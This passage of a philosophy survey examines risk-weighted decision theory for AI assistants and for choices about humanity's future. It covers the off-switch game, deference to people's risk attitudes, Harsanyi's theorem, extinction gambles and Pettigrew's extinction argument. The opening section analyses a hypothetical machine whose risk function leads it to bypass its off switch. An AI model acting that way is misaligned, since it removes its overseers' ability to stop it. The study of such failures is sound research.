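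So REU can make a machine either more or less deferential than expected utility does. In the earlier illustration, suppose the signal is the judgement of a human who is right 90% of the time. Waiting for that judgement scores 0.85 under expected utility, so the machine should wait, but −0.37 under REU, so the machine switches itself off. This wastes a good opportunity but is a fairly safe way to fail. With these two possible results, squaring probabilities never makes a machine act unasked when it would wait under expected utility, as long as the human is right more than half the time and being switched off has a fixed value.

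For an assistant responsible for part of humanity's future, switching off may itself be a gamble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0 and say that this loses no generality. That is true for expected utility, because only differences between options matter. Suppose the assistant runs a system that keeps things steady, and leaving it on has value 0. Switching it off is equally likely to make the future better by 3 or worse by 10, and the human is right about which 90% of the time. These are the same numbers as before, with the options exchanged. A machine that maximises expected utility waits for the human. For the machine that squares probabilities, waiting still scores −0.37, but the sure 0 now comes from carrying on, so it bypasses the off switch.

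Resolute choice can't prevent this, because waiting is already the worse policy at the start. More uncertainty about what the human wants might help, as it does in the original game, but a machine so unsure of its goals is also less useful. Neth adds that whether any machine that allows for human error will defer depends on its initial beliefs. The off-switch game appealed to researchers partly because nobody knows how to write down the right goals for a machine, and writing down the right initial beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard.

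## Choosing for other people: whose attitude to risk counts

The machine that bypassed its off switch weighed risks as Hugo does, but it isn't obvious that it should have. An assistant could accept everything Hugo wants from the future and still weigh the risks differently on his behalf. A choice about humanity's future also affects billions of other people, who disagree about risk, and most of them haven't been born.

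### One person

Thoma's survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) starts with a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment will certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The average loss from the risky treatment is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would take it. Someone who squares the 90% probability of avoiding the loss would treat it as equivalent to losing about 3.4 years, and would choose the certain loss instead. A doctor choosing for the patient could defer to the patient's attitude to risk, use her own, or follow a rule that is the same for every patient.

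Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we know, we ought to defer to that attitude. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves, because we would be responsible if things went badly. The survey replies that if the attitude is up to the chooser, it is unclear why the chooser may be more cautious but never bolder. In a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what people chose for them. People were more cautious when choosing for someone else in some settings and bolder in others.

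The usual reasons for deferring to a patient are that her wishes show what is good for her and that overriding them would be disrespectful. Whether these reasons apply to her attitude to risk depends on what kind of attitude it is. Suppose the doctor gives a cautious patient the risky treatment and she loses no years. She has still missed out on something she wanted if she dislikes risk in itself, but not if caution is only her strategy for getting more years. Buchak understands the risk function as a strategy, so her theory makes deference harder to defend.

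The survey compares such strategies to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces. Someone who buys the other lettuce for the shopper does not wrong them. Hugo's caution about extinction surely matters more to him than the habit does to the shopper, but he might still want someone bolder to act for him, as a timid person may want an aggressive lawyer, and an assistant can ask him whether he does. The case for deferring to a person's attitude to risk is strongest when someone acts as their proxy under instructions, though people disagree about whether an AI agent is a proxy or just a tool.

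### Buchak's default

Often we can't ask the people we are choosing for about their attitudes to risk. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes Buchak's rule for such cases, which is to assume that the person is as risk-avoidant as anyone can reasonably be. Buchak suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. For a coin toss this means r(½) = 1/6, compared with ¼ for Hugo. If the risk function is a power of p, someone who puts M halfway between X and F would then require about a 76% chance of F to give up M.

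Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title describes Buchak's main example. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that if we don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

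Buchak's reason is that people could reasonably fault us for taking a risk they wouldn't have taken, but not for being too cautious on their behalf. Thoma points out in a survey that she doesn't explain this asymmetry, and it is doubtful. An acquaintance who turns out to have a spasm, and would gladly have risked the heat, can complain about being left in pain.

Buchak has since offered another reason for defaulting to caution: choosing for someone under risk is like distributing goods among the people they might become, and the worst-off of these deserve special concern. But this seems to justify caution even when we know the person is bold, whereas her rule tells us to defer to them in that case. Hecht argues that boldness can be right when only a gamble could give someone a minimally decent life. If the safe option for humanity were permanent misery, a default of caution would be hard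 to defend.

Buchak extends the rule to future generations, arguing that because we don't know their attitudes to risk, decisions that mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant. She uses this to argue for a precautionary climate policy, and Pettigrew has used a version of the rule to argue that people who want to maximise total welfare should favour human extinction. Both arguments apply a rule for one person to a great many people.

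### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard result about choosing for many people is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose each person's preferences and society's ranking of lotteries all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society does too. Then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

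The bold plan has a utility of 0.7 for both Ada and Ben, while M has a utility of 0.9 for her and 0.4 for him. With equal weights, M scores 0.65, so society should choose the bold plan. Ada would need more than 60% of the weight for the cautious plan to win, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Suppose Ada and Ben both like coconuts least, and consider two ways of using a fair coin:

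- On heads, Ada gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ada gets an apple and Ben gets a coconut. On tails, Ada gets a coconut and Ben gets a strawberry.

Each person has the same chances either way, so unanimity makes the two tosses equally good. Let the outcome in which both get coconuts have value 0. If the social value of a toss is the average value of its outcomes, the first toss is worth half the value of giving both the apple and the strawberry. The second is worth half the sum of the values of giving only the apple and giving only the strawberry. So the value of giving both is the sum of the separate values. Unanimity also makes each separate value depend on the utility of the person who gets that fruit.

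Independence lets society value each side of the coin separately and add half of each value. If society squared probabilities instead, the same argument would make the value of giving both equal to the larger separate value plus three times the smaller one. Unlike a simple sum, this favours whoever gains less.

### When everyone prefers the worse plan

Without independence, it matters whether we add up people's welfare before or after allowing for risk. In an example from Mogensen's working paper, two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Suppose they are Grace and Hugo, who both square the probability of the better outcome. If we add up welfare first, the toss raises the total from 10 to 11 whichever way the coin lands, so we should toss. If we allow for risk first, the toss is worth 2.75 to each of them, or 5.5 in total, so we shouldn't.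 For two people who value a gamble at its average welfare, the toss is worth 5.5 each, and both methods give a total of 11.

A society that gives priority to people who have less could also refuse this toss. But the philosopher Simon Blessenohl found a dilemma that remains whatever view we take about distribution. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, we sometimes have to choose either an option that everyone likes less than an alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative. Two people with different attitudes are enough to show this. Dora averages, Grace squares probabilities, and a coin toss determines how well off each of them will be.

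| | Heads | Tails | Worth to Grace | Worth to Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Grace 5, Dora 11 | Grace 5, Dora 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Plan 2 | Grace 11.1, Dora 5.1 | Grace 0.1, Dora 5.1 | 2.85 | 5.1 |

Grace and Dora both prefer Plan 1, which gives the gamble to the person who minds it less. But however the coin lands, Plan 2 swaps the two amounts and adds 0.1 to each, so it is better as long as it doesn't matter who has which amount. In that case, deferring to Grace and Dora guarantees a worse result.

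The dilemma remains under expected utility. Emil satisfies independence, and he too would prefer Plan 1 if he took Grace's place, because he averages the square roots of welfare. Cibinel (2024) stresses in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* that the dilemma comes from measuring welfare separately from people's choices between gambles. If people's utilities defined their welfare, as Harsanyi thought, a welfare of 5 for Emil wouldn't be the same amount as 5 for Dora, and Plan 2 wouldn't simply swap the amounts.

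Violating independence creates a further problem even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, as Mogensen shows with the Allais gambles. Suppose Grace and Hugo value money in the same way, and each prefers A to B and D to C. One policy gives Grace A and Hugo D, and another gives Grace B and Hugo C. Both people prefer the first policy, yet the two policies pay out the same pair of prizes whichever ticket comes up. On ticket 1, for example, one person gets $1 million and the other gets nothing, and the policies differ only in who gets the million. If the second policy paid each of them a few dollars more, it would be sure to turn out better, but both would still reject it. This can't happen to two people who follow expected utility with the same utilities, because they never show the Allais pattern.

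Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to give Grace and Hugo the policy they want. The reason would have to be respect for their right to decide how to pursue their own welfare. Cibinel suggests instead that the goodness of an outcome depends on more than welfare. Equal shares might be better among cautious people, and unequal shares among people who would happily have gambled for them. But Cibinel finds that any such view either neglects welfare in some important way or gives some people priority because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices without risk.

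Pettigrew is willing to go against what everyone prefers. He points out that maximising welfare can already require this when people disagree about probabilities. In his reply to Mogensen, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he argues that we have to justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the act itself. Mogensen answers that this justification would mean little to Grace and Hugo. Their two policies score the same under every risk function, so citing the risk function they share gives them no reason for denying them the policy they both want.

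These conflicts occur when gains and losses fall on different people. If everyone had the same risk function and each future were equally good for everyone, adding up welfare before allowing for risk would give the same ranking as adding it up afterward. A choice between extinction and safety may roughly meet these conditions for people alive today.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak uses her default to argue that the interests of the worse off should count for more. She adapts a thought experiment from Harsanyi and John Rawls in which someone chooses how to distribute welfare without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks the distribution with the highest average welfare. Buchak's chooser is as risk-avoidant as is reasonable, so they give more weight to the possibility of being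 badly off. If this chooser squares probabilities, the worse off of two people gets a weight of ¾ and the better off ¼. This rule is called *rank-weighted* because each person's weight depends on their rank in welfare.

This covers distributions that are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks how to apply the rule when a policy's results are uncertain. We could score each outcome with the rank weights and then adjust for the risk between outcomes, or work out what the policy is worth to each person and then apply the rank weights to those figures. We could also treat everything as one lottery, in which the chooser doesn't know who they are or which outcome will occur. Here are Nebel's numbers, with Grace and Hugo as the two people.

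| Policy | Heads (Grace, Hugo) | Tails (Grace, Hugo) | Worth to Grace, Hugo | Outcomes first | People first | One lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| Q | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| S | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| T | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

If we score outcomes first, we rank P above Q, although both people prefer Q. If we start with people, we rank S above Q, although Q gives a better distribution whichever way the coin lands. On heads, for instance, Q gives them 32 and 28, while S gives them 32 and 24.

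Buchak's chooser would actually face the single lottery, which gives the worst ranking. It places T above both P and S, even though both people prefer S to T, and P's rank-weighted score is 32 on either heads or tails, while T's is only 31. This happens because the single lottery leaves out which amounts belong to the same person and which belong to the same outcome.

This damages Buchak's argument from the veil, though Nebel doesn't take it to refute REU or the view that the worse off matter more. Buchak wants policies that we can justify to each person, and it is hard to see how to justify T when everyone prefers S. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects to an earlier step, the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

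### People who may never exist

All these examples have the same people in every outcome. Choices about the long-run future don't, because a policy that changes the chance of extinction also changes who will ever live. Mogensen argues that this prevents respect for people's risk attitudes from guiding such choices. The argument runs as follows:

1. Respecting people's attitudes means working out what a gamble is worth to each person, by that person's own risk function, and only then combining the results. The Allais policies support this step, since adding up welfare first ignores what Grace and Hugo both want.
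2. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need their level of welfare in every possible outcome.
3. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome has no level of welfare there.
4. Nearly everyone in the long-run future exists in some of the possible outcomes and not in others.
5. So for nearly all of these people, there is no such thing as what the gamble is worth to them, and nothing to combine.

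Total welfare in each outcome is still well defined, so we could add up welfare first and then apply a cautious risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. But if step 1 is right, respect for the people affected can't be the reason for doing so. Expected value avoids this problem. A possible person's expected welfare is undefined too, but when the population is fixed, adding across people and averaging across outcomes give the same answer in either order, so someone who uses expected value has no reason to insist on starting with individuals.

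Someone could deny that step 4 matters by considering only people who are certain to exist and treating everyone else's welfare as a separate, impersonal moral concern. Mogensen finds this view reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future.

Some philosophers reject step 3 and say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, because something that doesn't exist has no level of anything. The view also has strange results for cautious people. Suppose one of a thousand equally likely people will be born with a welfare of 10, and all of them square probabilities. Each person's chance of one in a thousand counts as one in a million, so together they contribute 0.01 instead of 10. If the life would instead have a welfare of −10, they contribute almost −20. One life at −10 would then outweigh about two thousand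 lives at 10, just because nobody knew who would live them.

A third reply is to judge each gamble on the assumption that the person exists. For each possible population, we could work out what a plan is worth to each member, given that this population exists, and add up the results. We would then apply the risk function to the totals for the different populations. Mogensen tests this rule with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson. Grace is certain to exist, but Hugo and a third person, Kim, may not. All three square probabilities. The three columns are equally likely.

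| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without the extra life | Grace 4, Kim 0 | Grace 10, Hugo 0, Kim 0 | Grace 0, Hugo 10 |
| Plan with the extra life | Grace 4, Kim 0 | Grace 10, Hugo 0, Kim 0 | Grace 0, Hugo 10, Kim 1 |

The plans differ only in that the second gives Kim a life worth living in result 3. In the first plan, each result has a different population, so the totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the plan scores 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. In the second, results 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule combines them. Given that population, Grace and Hugo each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 each, and Kim has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. The total is 5.25, and the plan scores 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding a good life makes the score much lower because the rule lumps results 2 and 3 together, which distorts REU just as lumping two of Hugo's futures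 together did.

Mogensen shows that no known rule of this kind works, but doesn't prove that every such rule must fail. One answer to the argument would be a rule that combines what a gamble is worth to each person when the population is fixed, still gives a result when it isn't, and doesn't penalise a plan for adding a good life. Another would be to defend Pettigrew's view that only the risk function needs justifying, which would allow us to add up welfare first. The second seems more promising, but it means accepting that what Grace and Hugo both want doesn't settle what to do for them.

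### Choosing anyway

The argument is about the welfare of people who may never exist, not what living people want for the future. Ada can rank whole futures, including those she won't live to see, so her preferences among lotteries over them are well defined. An assistant could therefore still defer to people alive today, but they disagree with one another, and future people would have no say.

We can default to strong caution without knowing anyone's attitude to risk, but we would then turn down good gambles, perhaps including ones that nearly everyone alive would accept. Buchak's reason for this default also fails for future people, unless someone can answer Mogensen's argument.

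People could instead vote on how much risk to accept, or an assistant could average their attitudes. According to Thoma's survey, Scharding proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. Dietrich (2025) likewise proposes a form of utilitarianism that uses people's average attitude to risks in welfare. Pettigrew would give extra weight to more cautious people.

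Dora and Grace both value F at 100, M at 60 and X at 0. If we average their risk functions, the bold plan's 70% chance of F counts as (0.7 + 0.49)/2 = 0.595, so the plan scores 59.5 and narrowly loses to M. If we add a second person like Dora to the average, the plan scores 63 and wins. The choice therefore depends heavily on whose risk functions we include, and the unborn are left out. Emil has no curved risk function because his utilities already reflect his caution, so an assistant would first have to separate his attitude to risk from how good he thinks each future is. If the assistant applies the averaged function to total welfare, it will choose Plan 2 for Grace and Dora, which neither of them wants.

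Plain expected value avoids the conflict between adding up welfare before and after allowing for risk, and it still works when different people exist in different outcomes. Health economists often use it already, measuring how good various states of health are without asking about gambles and then choosing the policy with the highest average. But this requires a scale of value that doesn't come from gambles, and it imposes risk neutrality on people who may have good reasons for being cautious. If everyone alive shared Hugo's attitude to risk and his view of how good X, M and F are, they would all refuse a 1% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of flourishing, but a policy of maximising expected value would accept it.

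## Risk aversion and the survival of humanity

Someone who maximises expected value would accept even a very large risk of extinction for a big enough prize. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game to Sam Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep on playing, double or nothing.

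Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he was willing to play the game provided the two Earths never interacted. Otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway, in which case copying the Earth wouldn't double the value. Cowen asked whether he couldn't then "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that the game might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

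### One round and ten rounds

If one Earth is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, which is 2% better than not playing. Each later round offers the same 2% gain, because the survivors always stake everything. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but all of it comes from a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 Earths. In every other case, humanity is extinct.

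| Rule | Don't play | Play once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1.02 | play |
| Expected utility, with n Earths worth n/(n + 1) | 0.5 | 0.34 | don't play |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.52 | don't play |

The second rule has a *bounded* utility, which means that it never exceeds a ceiling, however large the outcome. Here one Earth is worth ½, two are worth ⅔, and no number of Earths reaches 1. Someone with a bounded utility may still play the first few rounds. If they value n Earths at n/(n + 100), for example, they would play twice and stop at four Earths. The ceiling ensures that they stop eventually, because near it a doubling adds too little utility to make up for a 49% chance of losing everything.

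A defender of playing can point out that the people on the second Earth would have lives as good as ours. If a million distant civilisations each played one round, there would almost certainly be about 1,020,000 Earths afterwards instead of a million. An impartial observer would therefore want them all to play, and it is hard to see why ours should be an exception.

This is a good argument if the other civilisations exist, but nobody knows that they do. It also supports only one round per civilisation. When one civilisation keeps playing, expected value doesn't pick out a best plan, because adding another round to any fixed number always raises the expected value, while a plan never to stop is certain to end in extinction. So Bankman-Fried's hope of an enormously valuable existence makes sense only if he stops at some point, and his rule never gives him a reason to. Many people would also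 object to a 49% chance of killing eight billion people who haven't agreed to it, though a utilitarian gives that objection no separate weight.

Hugo, who squares probabilities, refuses Cowen's game only because the prize is too small. If each win multiplied the number of Earths by four, a round would be worth 0.51² × 4 = 1.04 to him, more than the 1 he gets by declining, so he would play every time. After ten rounds, his chance of having anything left would be the same 0.12%.

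### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this kind of problem extends well beyond expected value theory. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, because it gives ten times as much life for a 0.1% lower chance. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving its owner 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the owner will almost certainly die that night.

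Any way of ranking such tickets must have at least one of these features:

- *Recklessness*: for any sure thing, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

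Suppose a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Then we can start with a certain prize and build a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay out but better than the one before, until the probability is as small as we like. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the certain prize, which is recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. Doing so would be awkward for an assistant, which needs a ranking to act on.

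Expected utility theory and REU are both reckless if utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one. REU values a chance p of a prize with utility u at r(p) × u, so if u can grow without limit, some prize is always large enough to justify the gamble. Hugo therefore needs a ceiling to avoid recklessness, however strong his risk aversion. In REU, that ceiling would have to reflect how good the outcomes are, because the risk function already represents his caution. In expected utility theory, it could also come from caution like Emil's, whose utilities are a curved function of value. Cleo is timid in the most extreme way, because she wouldn't give up M for any chance of F short of certainty.

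Ada, Ben and Hugo have avoided the problem so far because F is the best future on their lists, which puts an upper limit on value. It is harder to say whether the value of real futures has an upper limit. A utilitarian who thinks every good life adds the same amount of value will say it doesn't.

### What each choice costs

Timid people must let remote facts affect what they do here. The person in the table, for whom n Earths are worth n/(n + 1), refuses Cowen's game if ours is the only Earth. But if fifty other flourishing Earths exist and the game can't touch them, they accept it, because gaining an Earth and losing one now change their utility by almost the same small amount. Beckstead and Thomas point to a worse case, in which enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would be a trivial gain. REU with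 r(p) = p² and no ceiling on utility avoids this dependence on remote facts when the number of other Earths is known, since a fixed number adds the same amount to both options.

A ceiling on utility can also produce extraordinary caution at ordinary odds. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to someone's ceiling, and a fair coin gives them those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if it meant one more second of misery on tails. Timidity can still favor long shots. In a near-perfect society, helping everyone would hardly raise utility. A timid planner might instead choose to help a few people only in the unlikely event that historians are wrong and the past was terrible, because only then would there be much room for improvement.

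Some people prefer to ignore very unlikely extreme outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas develop a careful version of this approach, which uses the outcomes at the far ends of a gamble only to break ties. It is also timid, because a chance just below the probability threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

The St Petersburg gamble that Cowen mentioned shows one problem with recklessness. It pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possible payment adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, although every payment is finite. Someone who maximises that average would therefore swap any winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule ranks some gamble above each of its possible results, unless the rule sometimes fails to prefer an option that does at least as well in every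 case. Reckless people also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

This is a particular worry for an assistant that is unsure what its user values. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who averages over rival theories of value and gives any weight to a reckless one must be reckless too. So if a robot in the assistance game gives any weight to the possibility that the person's utility function is unbounded, that possibility could dominate its choices about very large prizes, even if the person is almost certainly timid.

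### When extinction is the safe option

Extinction has been the worst outcome so far, so caution has favoured survival. Now suppose there is also a future T in which humanity survives as long as in F but in misery, perhaps under a permanent tyranny. T is as bad as F is good, so Hugo's utilities for T, X and F are −2, 0 and 2. If survival leads to F with probability 0.6 and to T with probability 0.4, its average utility is 0.4, and someone who goes by averages wants humanity to survive. Hugo, using the same risk function that led him to protect M from a 1% risk of extinction, scores survival at −2 + 0.6² × 4 = −0.56 and therefore prefers extinction.

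Pettigrew (2022) builds an argument on this reversal in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Longtermists think improving the long-run future is the most urgent use of our resources, usually because its expected value is so large. Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation painlessly raises it by the same amount. Either way, the other futures keep their relative probabilities. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column below gives the weights in REU when r(p) = p¹·⁵.

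| Future | Value | Probability | Weight in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 100 in 10 million | 0.32 in 10 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy years, whereas saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 ordinary years. Under REU the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth of the miserable one's weight. This attitude to risk isn't extreme, since someone who has it values a 50% chance of 100 at about 35. With these figures, the ranking changes once the risk function's exponent passes about 1.4.

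Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction. It is less robust if art and knowledge make the happy future better than the miserable one is bad. With an exponent of 1.5, it fails once the happy future is worth more than about two and a half times what he assumed. The result also depends on his giving the happy future a very low probability. If we raise the probabilities of both futures but keep the happy one a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the result fails once the happy future's probability exceeds about one in 10,000, or about one in a hundred with Hugo's risk function. A cautious person who thinks that flourishing is a real prospect and that lasting misery is unlikely therefore has no reason to support the Quiet End Foundation.

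The argument so far applies only to cautious donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight roped hikers on a dangerous mountain. Their leader can't consult them, but knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that anyone making a choice that might harm a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are cautious, so even a bold donor might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

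Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction, and he writes of his own overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's measure of value, or with judging acts only by their outcomes.

### Replies to Pettigrew

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the hikers case more simply by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm they haven't agreed to. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out the patient's general attitude to risk.

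They add that our choices can change which attitudes future people have. Suppose a woman can either have a child in her twenties, who will be cautious and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child in her thirties, who will be bold and is sure to be moderately content. The cautious child's attitude favours having the later child, and the bold child's favours having the earlier one. If she must follow the attitude of the child she has, either choice will be wrong.

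Neither point is a reply to someone like Hugo, who is cautious on his own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply to him that there are better ways to avoid misery, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. For any given cut in the chance of T, moving that probability to a good future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever someone's attitude to risk. They also doubt that a quiet end is possible. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to comply, and the other routes, such as war or a ruined climate, could make a long miserable future more likely.

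These are good reasons for Hugo not to support any real attempt to cause extinction. They don't show that he is wrong to prefer extinction to the gamble of survival. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say that earlier extinction might still be better than later extinction if those were the only options.

They also find it odd that such a person would give up a chance to remove a risk that he or she considers unacceptable. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and another, each worth 100 if it becomes a utopia, −100 if it becomes a dystopia and 0 if it is extinct. There is a 70% chance that both civilisations would become utopias and a 30% chance that both would become dystopias. Someone who squares probabilities scores one such planet at −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2 and would rather it were extinct. This person could end life here now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of making it possible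 to end life on the other planet too. Ending life here now scores −2. Waiting, and then ending life wherever possible, scores −100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5. Waiting scores lower because the added chance that both planets are extinct takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia, much as a possible bad signal made an assistant refuse free information.

### A future with no average value

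Like Hugo's rule, maximizing expected value may not work for the long-run future. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the future's expected value may not exist.

Suppose life spreads through space in clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. If founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out, enormous totals of life are improbable, but not improbable enough to keep the average finite. Wilkinson models the total value, v, with a simplified distribution called the Aquila game, in which the probability density of large values shrinks in proportion to 1/v¹·⁵. Each tenfold range of values then adds about three times as much to the average as the range below it, so the positive values contribute infinity. Life might also be mostly miserable, and the negative values contribute minus infinity,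 which leaves the average undefined.

If we give this model even a tiny probability, expected value can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, because mixing in other possibilities doesn't remove the infinities.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a utility function that levels off towards a ceiling for very good futures and a floor for very bad ones, so that every gamble has an average utility. But this makes a person cautious about gambles between very good futures and risk-seeking about gambles between very bad ones, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially implausible. Hugo's rule doesn't avoid the problem. It weights the worst outcomes at about twice their probability, so the bad half still adds up to minus infinity. Wilkinson gets REU to work only by treating the good and bad halves separately, and accepts that REU's supporters may find this ad hoc.

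Wilkinson's preferred solution is risk-neutral. It orders the outcomes from worst to best, cuts the same small fraction off each end, and averages the rest. The option's value is the limit of this average as the fraction shrinks to zero. This agrees with expected value whenever expected value exists, and it values a symmetrical distribution at its midpoint. To compare all the options in Wilkinson's cases, we have to apply the method to the differences between options, and the resulting rule violates independence. So even someone with no special aversion to risk may have to give up independence, the axiom that Hugo violates. Wilkinson answers that keeping it would mean giving up other very plausible conditions.

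The rule is also reckless, because if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in humanity's chance of survival outweighs any finite benefit to people today. Wilkinson allows that this rule too could fail under more complicated models of the future, and the argument for departing from risk neutrality would then return.

### Growth in exchange for extinction risk

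Economists have asked the narrower question of how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that, while it runs, raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A planner who maximises expected total utility decides when to switch it off.

The planner compares the growth with the value of the lives at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10.

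How soon that happens depends on the shape of utility. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ)

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. The larger γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption falls. With γ = 1, the planner runs the system for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the system on, because 10 divided by 2 is already below six.

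In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year. These are the largest extinction risks the planner would accept for various benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives a person utility of no more than ū, so the planner is timid about consumption and would refuse some risks short of certain extinction, however much consumption they offered.

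Jones's planner isn't averse to risk about value, even though economists call γ a coefficient of risk aversion. Like Dora, the planner values each extra unit of resources less than the last, then averages value across the possible outcomes. An estimate of γ from people's gambles could also include caution like Emil's, but the planner would treat the whole estimate as a measure of how much consumption is worth. Jones points out that the planner is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies, though many people think the second is worse.

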